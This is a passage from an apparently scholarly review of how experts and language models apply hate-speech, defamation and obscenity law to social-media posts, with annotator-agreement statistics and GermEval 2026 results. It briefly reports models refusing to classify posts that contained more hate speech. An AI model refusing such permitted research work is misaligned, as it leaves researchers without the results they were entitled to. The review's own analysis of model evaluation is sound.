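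The annotators disagreed when context was missing. One tweet read "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two annotators thought the wording and the call for deportation did not necessarily show a racial motive. The third considered its timing, the political climate and the allusion to a wall on the US-Mexico border, and judged the tweet prosecutable. Korre and colleagues do not think either side was necessarily wrong. They think the case shows that annotators need clear instructions on whether to consider background information.

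Instructions of that kind would have settled only part of the disagreement. Even if all three had agreed that "them" meant Mexican immigrants, they would still have had to decide whether a demand to deport people incites hatred or violence against them. German prosecutors already have a rule for such demands. Freedom of expression generally protects a slogan like "Foreigners out!" when it stands alone, so Kums and colleagues list it as lawful, and Zufall and colleagues take the same view of "Refugees out!" in their 2020 version. A prosecutor following this rule could probably have found the tweet lawful without working out exactly what its author meant.

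Doctrine does not always help. The student annotators in Kums and colleagues' study could not agree, even after discussion, about a comment that praised the killing of police officers. Its legality depended partly on whether the commenter meant a recent crime, which the comment did not make clear. The researchers removed the comments on which the students still disagreed from the final dataset. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but a model tested on the dataset faces fewer borderline cases than a moderator would.

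### How much samples of this size can prove

With only 100 tweets, any estimate of κ is rough. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.02 to 0.29 for the Greek figure of 0.15 calculated above, and about 0.28 to 0.56 for the Italian figure of 0.42. The difference between Greek and Italian law is therefore probably real for these three annotators, but the difference between Italian law (0.42) and UK law (0.43) is too small to be meaningful.

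These ranges account for chance in which tweets were chosen but not in which annotators were chosen, which may matter more. Without the doctoral candidate in criminal law, κ would have been 0.59 under Italian law and 0.61 under UK law, close to the figure for Luo's law students, but still only 0.25 under Greek law.

The German figure comes from only three prosecutors. Zufall and colleagues intended it as an upper bound for the task, but agreement might be lower among prosecutors from different offices, or on real posts that refer to things outside the text. It might also be higher if prosecutors saw the whole conversation. Luo's α depends heavily on the 50 posts that the majority labelled as violations or unclear, so a few changed votes would move it noticeably.

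None of these studies reports giving the same expert the same post twice, so some of the disagreement may come from experts who would change their own answers, not from different readings of the law. A better study would have prosecutors from several offices independently label the same real posts, first without the surrounding conversation and then with it, and label some of them again after a few weeks.

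## Hate speech: what models do with the same statute

Researchers have given language models the same German statute that the prosecutors applied and, in one study, the same posts. When asked directly for a verdict on each post, the models did much worse than the prosecutors. Some newer models wrongly flagged far fewer lawful posts when they only answered questions about individual elements of the statute and an ordinary computer program worked out the verdict from those answers.

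### The elements of incitement to hatred

Section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code describes two forms of the offence. The NPD case concerned an attack on human dignity, which is the second. Von Cossel explains the first form as a tree of three conditions, and a post is punishable only if it meets all of them:

- *Attacking conduct.* The post incites hatred or calls for violent or arbitrary measures. Either is enough.
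- *Protected target.* The post attacks a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, a section of the population, or a person because he or she belongs to one of these.
- *Public peace.* The post is suited to disturbing the public peace, whether or not any disturbance follows.

Von Cossel applies the tree to a post that calls ethnic Germans a "degenerate subhuman race" of potatoes ("Kartoffel", or potato, is a derogatory word for a German) and says they deserve to be wiped out and replaced. The post meets the first condition because it calls for violence. It meets the second because Germans are a national group and, at about 90% of the country's residents, a section of the population rather than all of it. The third condition requires a realistic threat of exclusion. Von Cossel follows a legal commentary in holding that a majority does not face such a threat, so the post fails this condition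 and is not punishable incitement.

Von Cossel calls this a contested boundary case. A court could disagree about the last step, since the statute does not mention minorities and a call to kill people might alarm the public whoever the targets are. Lawyers may also agree on the verdict for different reasons. Under the interpretation in the 2020 version of Zufall's study, the statute does not protect Germans, so the post already fails the second condition. A test that scored each element separately would have to choose between these interpretations, even though both make the post lawful.

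### Asking for a verdict on the whole post

Ludwig and colleagues tested four openly available models (Command R+, Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and Qwen 2) on the 150 invented posts and compared their answers with the prosecutors' verdicts. All four models are now outdated.

The prompts drew on three levels of German law. At the constitutional level, the model had to determine whether freedom of speech under Article 5(1) of the Basic Law covered the post. At the statutory level, it had to determine whether the post was criminally relevant under section 130(1), either directly or by answering questions about its elements. At the case-law level, Ludwig and colleagues added definitions and examples from court decisions to those questions. They wrote six versions of each prompt and averaged the results, because small changes in wording can alter a model's answers.

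The table shows agreement with the prosecutors (κ) for seven of the ten kinds of prompt.

| Law in the prompt | Command R+ | Llama 3.1 | Phi-3 | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1), number only | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Article 5(1), full text | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Section 130(1), number only | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Section 130(1), full text | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
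| Questions about each element | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| The same, with court definitions | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| The same, with definitions and examples | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The highest model score was 0.41, compared with 0.79 for the prosecutors and 0.48 for the laypeople who used decomposition. That score occurred twice, both times with prompts that gave only the number of a provision. Adding the text of section 130(1) made three of the four models worse and did not improve the fourth, but adding court definitions helped all four with the questions about elements. Examples had mixed effects, partly because the models often refused to answer when the prompt contained more hate speech.

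Kums and colleagues also found that describing the law in the prompt could lower a model's score, although they had expected the opposite. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model sort comments into lawful ones and three groups of offences. Each prompt included one to ten labelled comments similar to the one being sorted. With ten examples, the model sorted about 83% of the comments correctly when the prompt did not describe the groups, but only 60% when it did.

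A model given ten similar comments with their labels can do well by copying the label of the closest match, so this result does not show that the model applied the law better without legal knowledge. The dataset made copying easier because it included 125 comments that an older model, GPT-3.5, had written to imitate real ones.

Ludwig and colleagues also checked whether the models were using section 130. They repeated the question with other section numbers, including section 123, which covers trespass, and section 1000, which does not exist. A model that applied the section named in the prompt should have answered "no" every time, so its κ with the prosecutors' verdicts on incitement should have been about 0. Command R+ scored 0.52 with the trespass section and 0.41 with the nonexistent one, both higher than its 0.32 with section 130. The model was probably judging how hateful each post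 was and ignoring the section number.

The wording of the law made a difference for Command R+. Its κ stayed at 0.32 when the prompt included the text of section 130, but fell to between 0.03 and 0.07 when the prompt quoted an irrelevant provision in full. The model evidently recognized that a law on trespass did not apply once the prompt included its text. Quoting the law did not help Qwen 2 in this way. Its κ was between 0.16 and 0.34 with irrelevant provisions, about the same as with section 130.

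Ludwig and colleagues also compared each model's answers to two questions about the same post: whether freedom of speech covers it, and whether it is punishable under section 130(1). They counted the answers as contradictory if both were "yes" or both were "no". A model that answered by coin toss would contradict itself half the time. Command R+ did so in 60% of cases when the prompts gave only the provisions' numbers and in 34% when they quoted the text. The rates for Qwen 2 were 27% and 38%. Ludwig and colleagues give no figures for the other two models.

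Some of these pairs of answers make legal sense, however. "Heil Hitler" is an offence under a different section, so a model could correctly say that freedom of speech does not protect it and that section 130(1) does not punish it. Two "yes" answers can also be technically right. German lawyers first ask whether a statement falls within freedom of expression, and then whether a law may restrict it, so a hateful opinion can fall within the freedom and still be punishable. The published rates are therefore an upper limit on how often the models actually contradicted themselves. These legal distinctions are unlikely to explain the 60%, though, because the same model's rate on the same posts nearly halved once the prompts quoted the law.

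Of the statute's individual elements, the models had most trouble with incitement to hatred, where neither exceeded a κ of 0.05 with any prompt. For calls for violence, κ with court definitions was 0.68 for Qwen 2 and 0.52 for Command R+. For identifying the target, the best κ was 0.51, from Qwen 2. The people in Zufall's earlier study had the same trouble with incitement. The vagueness of "hatred" probably explains part of the models' difficulty, but a model that had not understood the definition would also get a κ this close to 0.

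### Letting a program apply the logic

Von Cossel tested six newer models on Zufall's full dataset of about 1,000 posts, most of them real. Each model classified the posts using three methods.

The short prompt named section 130(1) and asked for a yes or no. The long prompt added the statute's text, a definition of each element and an explanation of how the elements combine. It told the model to work through the elements in the style of a German legal opinion before giving its verdict.

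The third method, Rulemapping, gives the model one question at a time, such as whether the post attacks a section of the population, along with a short summary of the relevant law. The model only answers each question yes or no. A program then combines the answers into a verdict on the whole post, using a fixed tree slightly more detailed than the one above.

The table shows precision and recall, in that order, on the 868 posts in the main comparison.

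| Model | Short prompt | Long prompt | Rulemapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.35 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.69 | 0.86 / 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.37 / 0.91 | 0.34 / 0.99 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
| GPT-o1 | 0.34 / 1.00 | 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.28 / 1.00 | 0.37 / 0.93 | 0.48 / 0.91 |
| OSS 120B | 0.34 / 0.95 | 0.37 / 0.94 | 0.75 / 0.50 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.33 / 0.97 | 0.29 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 0.14 |

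These figures imply that about 79 of the 868 posts counted as unlawful. With the short prompt, GPT-4o found about 72 of them but also flagged about 122 lawful posts. With Rulemapping, it found about 66 and wrongly flagged about 14. A platform that removes whatever the model flags would therefore miss about six more unlawful posts with Rulemapping, but wrongly remove over a hundred fewer lawful ones.

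A lack of legal information does not explain the over-flagging, because the long prompt contained the same definitions and logic in words. That prompt raised precision noticeably only for Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3, and Mistral Large then missed many more unlawful posts. Von Cossel credits Rulemapping's fixed logic. With the long prompt, a model's final verdict can contradict its own findings on the elements. But Rulemapping also makes the model consider each element in isolation, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Researchers could separate them by having a model answer all the questions in one prompt and letting a program combine the answers.

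The same strict logic can make a model miss most violations. GPT-5 mini found nearly all the unlawful posts with either prompt but only about 11 of the 79 with Rulemapping. Every condition is necessary, so one wrong "no" is enough to clear an unlawful post. If a model correctly says "yes" to each of three conditions 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will find 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the unlawful posts. At 52% per condition, it will find 14%, which is about the share GPT-5 mini found. Extreme caution about a single condition, such as public peace, would have the same effect. Von Cossel attributes GPT-5 mini's result to poor calibration, meaning that its threshold for saying "yes" was too high. Its answers to the separate questions would show whether one condition was responsible.

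Von Cossel suggests using a short prompt to screen large numbers of posts, Rulemapping to check the ones it flags, and human experts to review what remains. This would save the experts a lot of work, but they would never see the unlawful posts that Rulemapping had cleared, which is about one in six with GPT-4o.

Other studies found decomposition less useful. In Ludwig's tests, no model did better when asked about the elements without court definitions than when the prompt simply named section 130. Ludwig and Altmann, in *Munich_Z@GermEval Shared Task 2025*, tested somewhat newer open models on the related task of recognizing attacks on Germany's democratic order. The models had F1 scores of 0.51 to 0.56 when told to reason step by step, and 0.44 to 0.49 when the task was split by hand.

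The quality of the questions may explain part of the difference. A legal researcher spent about three hours building von Cossel's tree and another four or five refining it against about 50 pilot posts. If the short and long prompts were not refined in a similar way, some of Rulemapping's advantage may come from the refinement.

### Offensive or illegal

Von Cossel calls the confusion of moral offensiveness with illegality *scope drift*, and proposes that it occurs because models learn about hate speech mostly from material that has little to do with criminal law. To show how far the two categories differ, von Cossel cites a German dataset with roughly nine times as many toxicity labels as illegality labels.

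The dataset comes from *DeTox* (Demus, Pitz and colleagues, 2022), for which students labeled 10,278 German comments from Twitter. They marked 1,115 as hate speech and 131 as criminally relevant, a ratio of 8.5 to one. Toxicity was a separate category, and 9.63% of the comments were toxic compared with 1.27% that were criminally relevant, a ratio of 7.6 to one. Von Cossel's ratio is closer to the one for hate speech than the one for toxicity, but both support the general point.

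The DeTox labels are a poor guide to the law because the students who assigned them had no legal training and had to choose among 14 sections of the Criminal Code. Kums and colleagues later had prosecutors and trained annotators relabel several hundred of the comments, and they report that the new labels differed significantly from the originals. DeTox also cannot show why models over-flag, because it records people's judgments of comments and has no information about the models' training data.

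Ludwig's test with the wrong section numbers is more direct evidence of scope drift, since Command R+ kept picking out hateful posts when the question was about trespass. Ludwig and Altmann saw a similar pattern in posts that belonged in none of the categories of attack on the democratic order but that every model misclassified with every prompt. Half of these contained a call for violence, such as "Someone should shoot him!", that was not clearly directed at the government or its officials. The models seem to have reacted to the violence regardless of its target. This was only a handful of posts, because the test included just 50 of that class.

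In von Cossel's most striking example, most models flagged posts about Holocaust denial when given the short and long prompts, although the question was only about section 130(1). Denying the Holocaust is a crime under section 130(3), so a model that flags a denial has applied the wrong subsection but is right that the post is illegal, and a moderator would want to know about it. Some models also flagged posts that only mentioned Holocaust denial, which is a worse mistake because such a post may be a news report or a condemnation.

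### Problems with the reference labels

Two laypeople produced the reference labels for von Cossel's main comparison. Von Cossel left out the 132 posts on which they disagreed, which probably include many of the borderline cases. The models did worse on a separate set of 102 posts that a lawyer had labelled. GPT-4o's precision with Rulemapping was 0.83 in the main comparison and 0.62 on the lawyer-labelled set. Von Cossel thinks the larger share of borderline posts in the lawyer-labelled set is a likely reason.

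Nine of the lawyer's 102 posts were unlawful. GPT-4o with Rulemapping found eight of them, but with so few cases, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.52 to nearly 1. The evidence that Rulemapping reduces false alarms is stronger. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 22 of the 93 lawful posts with the long prompt and five with Rulemapping.

Neither set of labels fully matches section 130. Zufall and colleagues left the public peace requirement out of their EU-based labelling scheme because only a few member states have it, and the lawyer used the same scheme. The post about German potatoes comes from this dataset. The scheme should count it as punishable because it calls for violence against a national group, but under von Cossel's analysis it is lawful. A model that applied German law as von Cossel does would therefore be marked wrong for this post. Some of GPT-5 mini's apparent misses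 could be of this kind, though probably few posts attack a majority.

The number of unlawful posts is also puzzling, because von Cossel's figures imply about twice as many in 868 posts as the 40 that Zufall and colleagues counted in their whole dataset. Von Cossel says that the labels follow Zufall's logic, but the rule must have been broader in practice. It may have covered groups such as refugees, whom the EU standard leaves out. Under the narrower rule, some of the models' correct flags would have counted as false alarms, and precision would probably have been lower for all three methods.

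Von Cossel is affiliated with a Max Planck Institute and with the Rulemapping Group, the company behind the method. The experiments used proprietary software, but Von Cossel has published every model's verdict on every post, so others can check the calculations. It would be a stronger test if an independent team built its own tree and applied it to new posts labelled by prosecutors.

The results may also be out of date. The newest models in von Cossel's comparison, GPT-5 mini and OSS 120B, date from 2025, and neither was OpenAI's strongest model even then. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), an entry in a German competition on detecting harmful posts, describes current systems as only partly sensitive to the thresholds in the law, but the studies it cites for this are from 2023 and 2025, including those by Ludwig and Kums. A frontier model of 2026 might over-flag much less with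 a plain prompt, leaving Rulemapping less to correct.

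## Defamation: fact, opinion and the balancing of rights

Defamation law protects the reputation of particular people and organisations. A court applying it may have to determine whether a statement is true, which the post alone rarely shows. It may also have to weigh the speaker's freedom of expression against the target's honour. Both tasks are hard to reduce to a yes-or-no question about a text.

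Binns and Edwards (2024) explain in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* that, in English law, someone defames a person by publishing false information that tends to damage that person's reputation in the eyes of a reasonable person. A court therefore has to decide what the words mean, whether they lower the person's standing, whether they state a fact or an opinion, whether they are true, and whether a defence such as honest opinion applies. The answer to one question often determines the next.

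### Meaning, fact and truth

In *Stocker v Stocker*, a woman had written on Facebook that her former husband "tried to strangle" her, and he sued for libel. The trial judge looked up "strangle" in a dictionary, which gave two meanings: to kill by squeezing the throat, and to squeeze the throat painfully. Because the husband had evidently succeeded in squeezing her throat, the judge reasoned that "tried" must mean he had tried to kill her. The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed it in 2019. Because people skim Facebook posts much as they follow a conversation, the court held that an ordinary reader would have understood only that he had gripped her by the neck. This reading settled the case, because the evidence showed that he had gripped her neck but not that he had tried to kill her.

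Words that are harmless in themselves can also damage a reputation. Binns, a professor at Oxford, found that a clickbait website had attributed to him a quotation about robots and emotions that he could not remember giving. Binns and Edwards assume that a language model invented it. The quotation was bland, but they argue that being associated with such a website might lower his standing, since English courts expect reasonable readers to read between the lines. A lawyer who applies this test has to predict how other people will react, and can get this wrong despite knowing the law.

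The Ohio Supreme Court reached opposite conclusions about whether the same newspaper column stated fact or opinion. After a fight at a high-school wrestling match, a columnist wrote that the coach, Michael Milkovich, and the school superintendent had lied under oath about it. Both men sued. The court ruled in the coach's case in 1984 that the column was factual, but in the superintendent's case in 1986 that it was opinion.

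In the coach's case, *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), the US Supreme Court refused to create a separate exemption for opinion. Writing "in my opinion" before "Jones is a liar" does not help the writer, because the sentence still implies facts about Jones. The test is whether a reasonable reader could take the words to state or imply something that can be proved false. The majority thought the column met this test, since perjury can be proved or disproved. Two dissenting justices accepted most of the majority's account of the law but thought readers would realise that the columnist was guessing.

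Even if everyone agrees that a statement is one of fact rather than opinion, it may be impossible to establish whether it is true. In England, the defendant normally has to prove that a defamatory statement is true. In the United States, a plaintiff who sues the press over a matter of public concern has to prove that it is false. A claim over an accusation that nobody can prove or disprove could therefore succeed in England and fail in the United States.

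### Six questions from the German Criminal Code

Germany treats defamation as a crime as well as a civil wrong. Section 185 of the Criminal Code covers insult. Section 186 covers disparaging factual claims made to third parties that cannot be proved true, and section 187 covers claims that the speaker knows to be false. Zufall, Horsmann and Zesch (2019), in *From Legal to Technical Concept*, turned the three sections into a series of yes-or-no questions about the text of a post. It amounts to six steps:

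| Question | Effect of the answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the post target a living person or a specific group? | If not, it is not punishable. |
| 2. Does it disparage the target? | If not, it is not punishable. |
| 3. Is it a factual claim? | If so, the scheme stops, because a court would have to take evidence. |
| 4. Is it an abusive insult? | If so, it is punishable. |
| 5. Is the topic of public interest? | If so, free expression usually prevails. |
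| 6. Is it abusive criticism? | If so, the target's honour usually prevails. |

"My school's language teachers are all idiots" targets a specific group, but "Refugees out!!" does not, because refugees are too large a group for each member to feel personally dishonoured. "Minister M slept during the discussion" is a factual claim, so it gets no verdict under the scheme. A post that mixes facts with evaluation counts as a value judgment if the evaluation dominates, and it then goes on to step 4.

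An abusive insult breaks a taboo by its wording alone. By 2019, according to Zufall and colleagues, the Federal Constitutional Court had accepted only one example, calling a disabled person a "cripple". Whether a statement is abusive criticism depends on its purpose. A post that calls a minister an "asshole" who is lying to everyone is not abusive criticism if it also makes a point about public money. Zufall and colleagues evidently treat this accusation of lying as a value judgment, whereas the accusation in *Milkovich* counted as factual. The difference is defensible, because Milkovich was accused of lying about a particular event in particular testimony, but a rater could easily miss that difference.

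Steps 5 and 6 lead to a verdict only when both support the same outcome. A post on a topic of public interest that is not abusive criticism is usually lawful, and abusive criticism on a private matter is usually punishable. If a post is abusive criticism on a topic of public interest, or non-abusive criticism on a private matter, a judge has to balance the two rights in light of all the circumstances. Zufall and colleagues deliberately left this balancing out of the scheme.

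Two fully qualified lawyers applied the scheme to about 200 German tweets, mostly about politics. Their agreement (κ) was 0.96 on whether a post addressed a living person, 0.82 on whether it was a factual claim and 0.68 on whether it was abusive criticism. They answered every question the same way for 82% of the posts (κ = 0.72). Agreement on the final verdict was probably higher, since different answers can lead to the same verdict.

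The agreement figures for the later steps are probably inflated. On abusive insults, the lawyers agreed on 92.5% of the posts with a κ of 0.82, which implies a chance agreement of about 58%. But abusive insults made up less than 2% of the full dataset, so chance agreement would have been well above 90% if both lawyers had only answered yes or no. The calculation probably also counted "never got this far" as an answer. If so, agreement at steps 1 to 3 raised the score at step 4, and the 0.68 for abusive criticism overstates how well the lawyers agreed on the posts that reached that step.

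Courts also disagree about what counts as abusive criticism. Henrich (2019), in *Federal Constitutional Court on the difference between expression of an opinion*, describes a case in which the lower courts had wrongly classified remarks as such. The deciding factor was whether the remarks had a factual basis.

Laypeople found the whole scheme difficult. When three student assistants from outside law voted on each question, the majority matched the lawyer's complete set of answers for only 38% of the posts (κ = 0.25). The figure for crowd workers was 18% (κ = 0.05). These low figures are partly explained by the fact that a mistake about the target at step 1 can produce up to five further mistakes. The laypeople also had a narrower idea of disparagement than lawyers do. Legally, even "I am not sure whether John knows what he's doing" is disparaging, because it alleges a shortcoming.

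The results also show that offensive tweets are often not illegal. Earlier annotators had marked 844 of the tweets as offensive. The lawyer found no protected target in 419 of them and judged another 333 not punishable, or usually not. The lawyer classed the remaining 92 (11%) as factual claims, cases for balancing or probably punishable.

### What the balancing involves

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Clarification of constitutional standards applying to criminal convictions for derogatory statements* (2020) describes the facts judges have to weigh, few of which appear in the text of a post. They include whether the speaker was contributing to public debate or just stirring up feeling against someone, whether the target was a politician or a minor official, whether the speaker had a plausible reason for the remark, whether it was made in the heat of the moment, and how many people saw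 it.

The court applied these standards to four convictions for insult and let two stand. One was of a father who had lost a long dispute over contact with his daughter and called the judges "antisocial judicial criminals" on his blog. The other was of a library user who had questioned a city official's sanity in a court filing. The court overturned the convictions of a lawyer who had described an official's conduct as malicious and "generally antisocial", and of a taxpayer who had called a finance minister a "left-wing failure".

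Both the blogger and the lawyer were convicted over statements that included the word "antisocial", but only the blogger's conviction stood, so a list of forbidden words would not have distinguished the cases. The blogger had repeatedly named the judges and publicly posted their photographs. The lawyer had written a formal complaint about a dispute involving the official, and the criminal court had considered the words only in the abstract.

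The court reviews whether judges identified the relevant considerations and gave them enough weight, and within those limits it leaves the outcome to them. Two judges could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same remark without either violating the constitution. The court did not hold that the lawyer's and the taxpayer's remarks were lawful, so a researcher who recorded every overturned conviction as "lawful" would misread the rulings.

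The litigation over comments about the Green politician Renate Künast shows how much the balancing of rights can affect the outcome. In 2019 Künast asked a Berlin court to let Facebook disclose who had written 22 abusive comments about her. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court found none of them unlawful, reasoning that they related to a factual issue and that politicians must tolerate more criticism. In March 2020 an appeal court found that some of the comments clearly went too far, but still considered ten lawful.

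The Federal Constitutional Court (2021) then held that courts must normally balance honour against free expression before finding an insult. DW reported that the lower courts had not done so properly and that the case went back to the appeal court. In November 2022 the same appeal court found all the comments unlawful, according to *In drei Jahren durch alle Instanzen* (2022), a press release from HateAid, which funded the case. As with the NPD poster, the reference label for ten of the comments would have depended on which ruling a researcher used.

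### How models did at GermEval 2026

One of the four tasks in the 2026 GermEval, a German language-technology competition, covered defamatory offences. KONVENS's *Workshops, GermEval, Tutorials* lists Zufall and Ludwig among the organisers. The data came from a right-wing extremist network on Twitter. The organisers released 3,263 tweets labelled under the 2019 scheme, of which 415 (about 13%) were positive. They withheld the labels of another 577 tweets for the final test.

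*MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* compares ways of prompting four open models on this task. The shortest prompt gave only the numbers and titles of the three sections. Another added a description of the offences. A third listed all six steps, and a fourth set-up asked about each step in a separate prompt. Most runs also included eight labelled tweets as examples, often chosen for their similarity to the tweet being classified.

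More legal detail generally helped, contrary to what Ludwig and colleagues had found for incitement. Averaged across the models, macro F1 rose from 0.53 with titles only to 0.59 with separate steps. The choice of model mattered far more. Choosing similar examples was barely better than choosing them at random.

The best run with retrieved examples used Gemma-4 26B, an open model from Google, with all six steps in one prompt. Its macro F1 was 0.733. The table converts the run's precision (0.445) and recall (0.740) into counts for 1,000 tweets, assuming that 130 are unlawful. It also includes results for a smaller Gemma model that the team trained on the labelled tweets, and for a simple program that copies the label of the tweet with the most similar wording.

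| System | Unlawful tweets found | Unlawful tweets missed | Lawful tweets flagged | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 26B, retrieved examples | 96 | 34 | 120 | 0.733 |
| Smaller Gemma, trained on the task | 56 | 74 | 24 | 0.741 |
| Copying the most similar tweet | 47 | 83 | 73 | 0.644 |

The two Gemma systems have nearly the same macro F1 but would suit different jobs. A moderator using the first would read 216 flagged tweets to find 96 unlawful ones. The second would flag only 80 tweets but miss more than half of the unlawful ones. Neither is good enough to remove posts by itself, and the MUCnoHARM team recommends using such models only to select posts for human review. Even this use has limited value for prosecutors, because they usually pursue these offences only if the victim asks them to.

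OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a macro F1 of only 0.440 when the prompt gave just the section titles. A program that never flagged anything would have scored about 0.47. GPT-5.5 was almost certainly over-flagging. If it found every unlawful tweet, a score of 0.440 would mean that it also flagged more than half of the lawful ones. Its score rose to 0.716 with separate legal steps and retrieved examples of how the annotators had labelled similar tweets. The team added both at once, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

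These scores probably understate what the models could do. The team turned off the models' thinking modes and let them answer only "True" or "False", so a model given all six steps in one prompt could not write down its answer to each step, as a law student would.

The winning team trained its models instead of relying on prompts. In *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*, Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026) had nine trained models vote on each tweet and reached a macro F1 of 0.830 on the final test, compared with 0.74 for MUCnoHARM's best entry. The team's largest model, with 128 billion parameters, scored 13 points higher after training than with its best prompt. The test probably contained only about 70 unlawful tweets, so small differences between systems could be due to chance, but a gap of nine points is less likely to be.

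A trained model can learn to reproduce the annotators' judgments, whether or not a court would agree with them. Neither team's paper reports agreement between annotators, so a macro F1 of 0.830 cannot be compared with human performance on the same tweets. The MUCnoHARM paper describes laypeople's use of the scheme in 2019 as reasonably reliable. That is generous given the students' κ of 0.25 for the complete set of answers, although they may have agreed more on the final verdict.

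The anonymised tweets also omit who was being insulted, which German judges would want to know. One tweet labelled as unlawful calls someone a "red" blockhead, with a placeholder where the name had been. The label is plausible if the target was a private person, but if the target was a politician, the remark resembles the taxpayer's "left-wing failure", for which the Constitutional Court overturned a conviction. The annotators may have seen the name, but a model given only the placeholder lacks that information.

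### Recording "undecided" as "not punishable"

The competition allowed only two labels, while the 2019 scheme leaves some posts undecided. The MUCnoHARM team treated every undecided post as "not punishable", citing the principle that a court should decide for the accused when in doubt. The team therefore prompted the model to answer "not relevant" as soon as it finds that a post is a factual claim.

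This removes two of the three offences from the task. In Zufall and colleagues' reading of the law, sections 186 and 187 deal with untrue factual claims on social media, and section 185 with value judgments. A model that follows the prompts can therefore find only insults. It would classify the tweet "I saw Mr. A buying drugs yesterday evening" as not relevant, although the tweet is a textbook accusation.

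The default also fits section 186 badly. Criminal courts normally resolve doubts about the facts in favour of the accused, but under section 186 a speaker can be punished if nobody can establish that a disparaging claim is true. The prompt used by Steigerwald and colleagues follows the statute on this point and counts unproven factual claims as punishable. The two teams thus gave their models opposite instructions for the same tweets. Whichever convention the organisers used, one team's model would lose points for following its prompt.

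The effect on the scores may be modest. At most about 2% of the posts in the 2019 dataset were factual claims. If the share at GermEval was similar, factual claims could account for no more than about a fifth of the 120 lawful tweets per 1,000 that Gemma-4 26B flagged.

Posts that need balancing raise a different problem, because the principle of deciding for the accused applies when a court is unsure what happened. A judge who knows what happened still has to decide whether honour outweighs free expression, and may not acquit merely because the question is difficult. In the blogger's case, the criminal court found that his attacks on the judges were not abusive criticism, because they were connected to a real dispute. Under the scheme, his posts would then either be usually lawful or need balancing, depending on whether the topic was of public interest. The team's default treats both results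 as "not punishable". But the Constitutional Court upheld his conviction and thought a different outcome would hardly have been possible.

A two-way label also omits the reason a post was cleared. "John is a good teacher" and the accusation about buying drugs get the same label, although the first is plainly lawful and the second depends on evidence. Flagging either one therefore counts as the same error. The team acknowledges that the opposite default would be defensible for a tool that selects posts for human review, since a reviewer can look for the missing facts.

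When Gemma-4 26B received the steps separately and without examples, it returned requests for more context on 648 tweets, about a fifth of the total, instead of classifying whether they targeted a protected person or group. Many of these tweets were ambiguous because a pronoun such as "they" could refer to almost anyone. The team excluded these replies from the scores. Once the prompts included examples that always ended in "True" or "False", the model nearly always gave a definite answer, even though the tweets were no clearer.

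A third label would distinguish undecided posts from lawful ones, especially if it recorded whether the target, the truth of a claim or the balancing of rights was unresolved. One member of the MUCnoHARM team has already labelled 797 of the tweets step by step, so researchers could separate the two groups in that part of the dataset without starting again.

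## Obscenity: a definition that refers to community standards

American states can punish people for distributing obscene material, but what counts as obscene depends partly on where the jury sits. A lawyer who applies the definition has to know both the law and what people there think about sexual material.

### The Miller test

The leading case, *Miller v. California* (1973), began when a restaurant in Newport Beach, California, received an envelope of unsolicited brochures advertising sexually explicit books and a film. The manager and his mother opened it and complained to the police, and a jury convicted the sender. The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the conviction and replaced the earlier definitions of obscenity with a three-part test, under which a work is obscene only if it meets all three parts.

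| Part | What the jury must find | Whose standard applies |
|---|---|---|
| Prurient interest | The work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex. | The average person, applying contemporary community standards |
| Patent offensiveness | The work shows or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines. | The same |
| Lack of serious value | The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. | A reasonable person |

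California's statute at the time defined "prurient" as shameful or morbid. The test consists of standards, except for the list of sexual conduct in its second part, which resembles a precise rule because anyone can compare a picture with it.

The Court described prurient appeal and patent offensiveness as "essentially questions of fact" and thought the country was too big and diverse for a single national standard. It said the Constitution did not require the people of Maine or Mississippi to accept public depictions that were tolerated in Las Vegas or New York City. It also accepted that two juries might reach different conclusions about the same material, as they might under any criminal statute.

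The reasonable-person standard for value comes from a later case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pope v. Illinois* (1987). Two bookstore attendants had sold magazines to police detectives, and the trial judges told the juries to decide every part of the test by the views of ordinary adults in Illinois. The Supreme Court held that this was wrong for the third part, value, because a work's value does not vary with how much local approval it has won, and a work may have serious value even if only a minority of people think so.

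Justice Scalia joined this ruling but doubted that anyone could assess artistic value objectively, given that accomplished people have found art in the replication of a soup can. Justice Blackmun agreed that reasonable people may differ about artistic merit, but he took the ruling to mean that even a minority view among them may be enough to protect a work. On that reading, the third part has a default much like the German one for ambiguous statements. If competent critics disagree about whether a novel has serious value, that is itself a reason to find it lawful, though jurors would still have to decide which critics were reasonable.

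### Two other ways to define obscenity

Before 1973, the Supreme Court justices could not agree on a test for obscenity. In 1964 they reviewed the case of Nico Jacobellis, a cinema manager whom an Ohio court had fined $2,500 for possessing and showing Louis Malle's film *Les Amants*. Six justices found that the film was not obscene, but no more than two joined any one opinion, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Jacobellis v. Ohio*. Justice Stewart concluded that states could punish only hard-core pornography. He declined to define it and said that perhaps he never could, "but I know it when I see it".

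Stewart's verdicts may have been stable, but he gave no instructions for reaching them, so a colleague could only have tried to replicate them by guessing how he would react.

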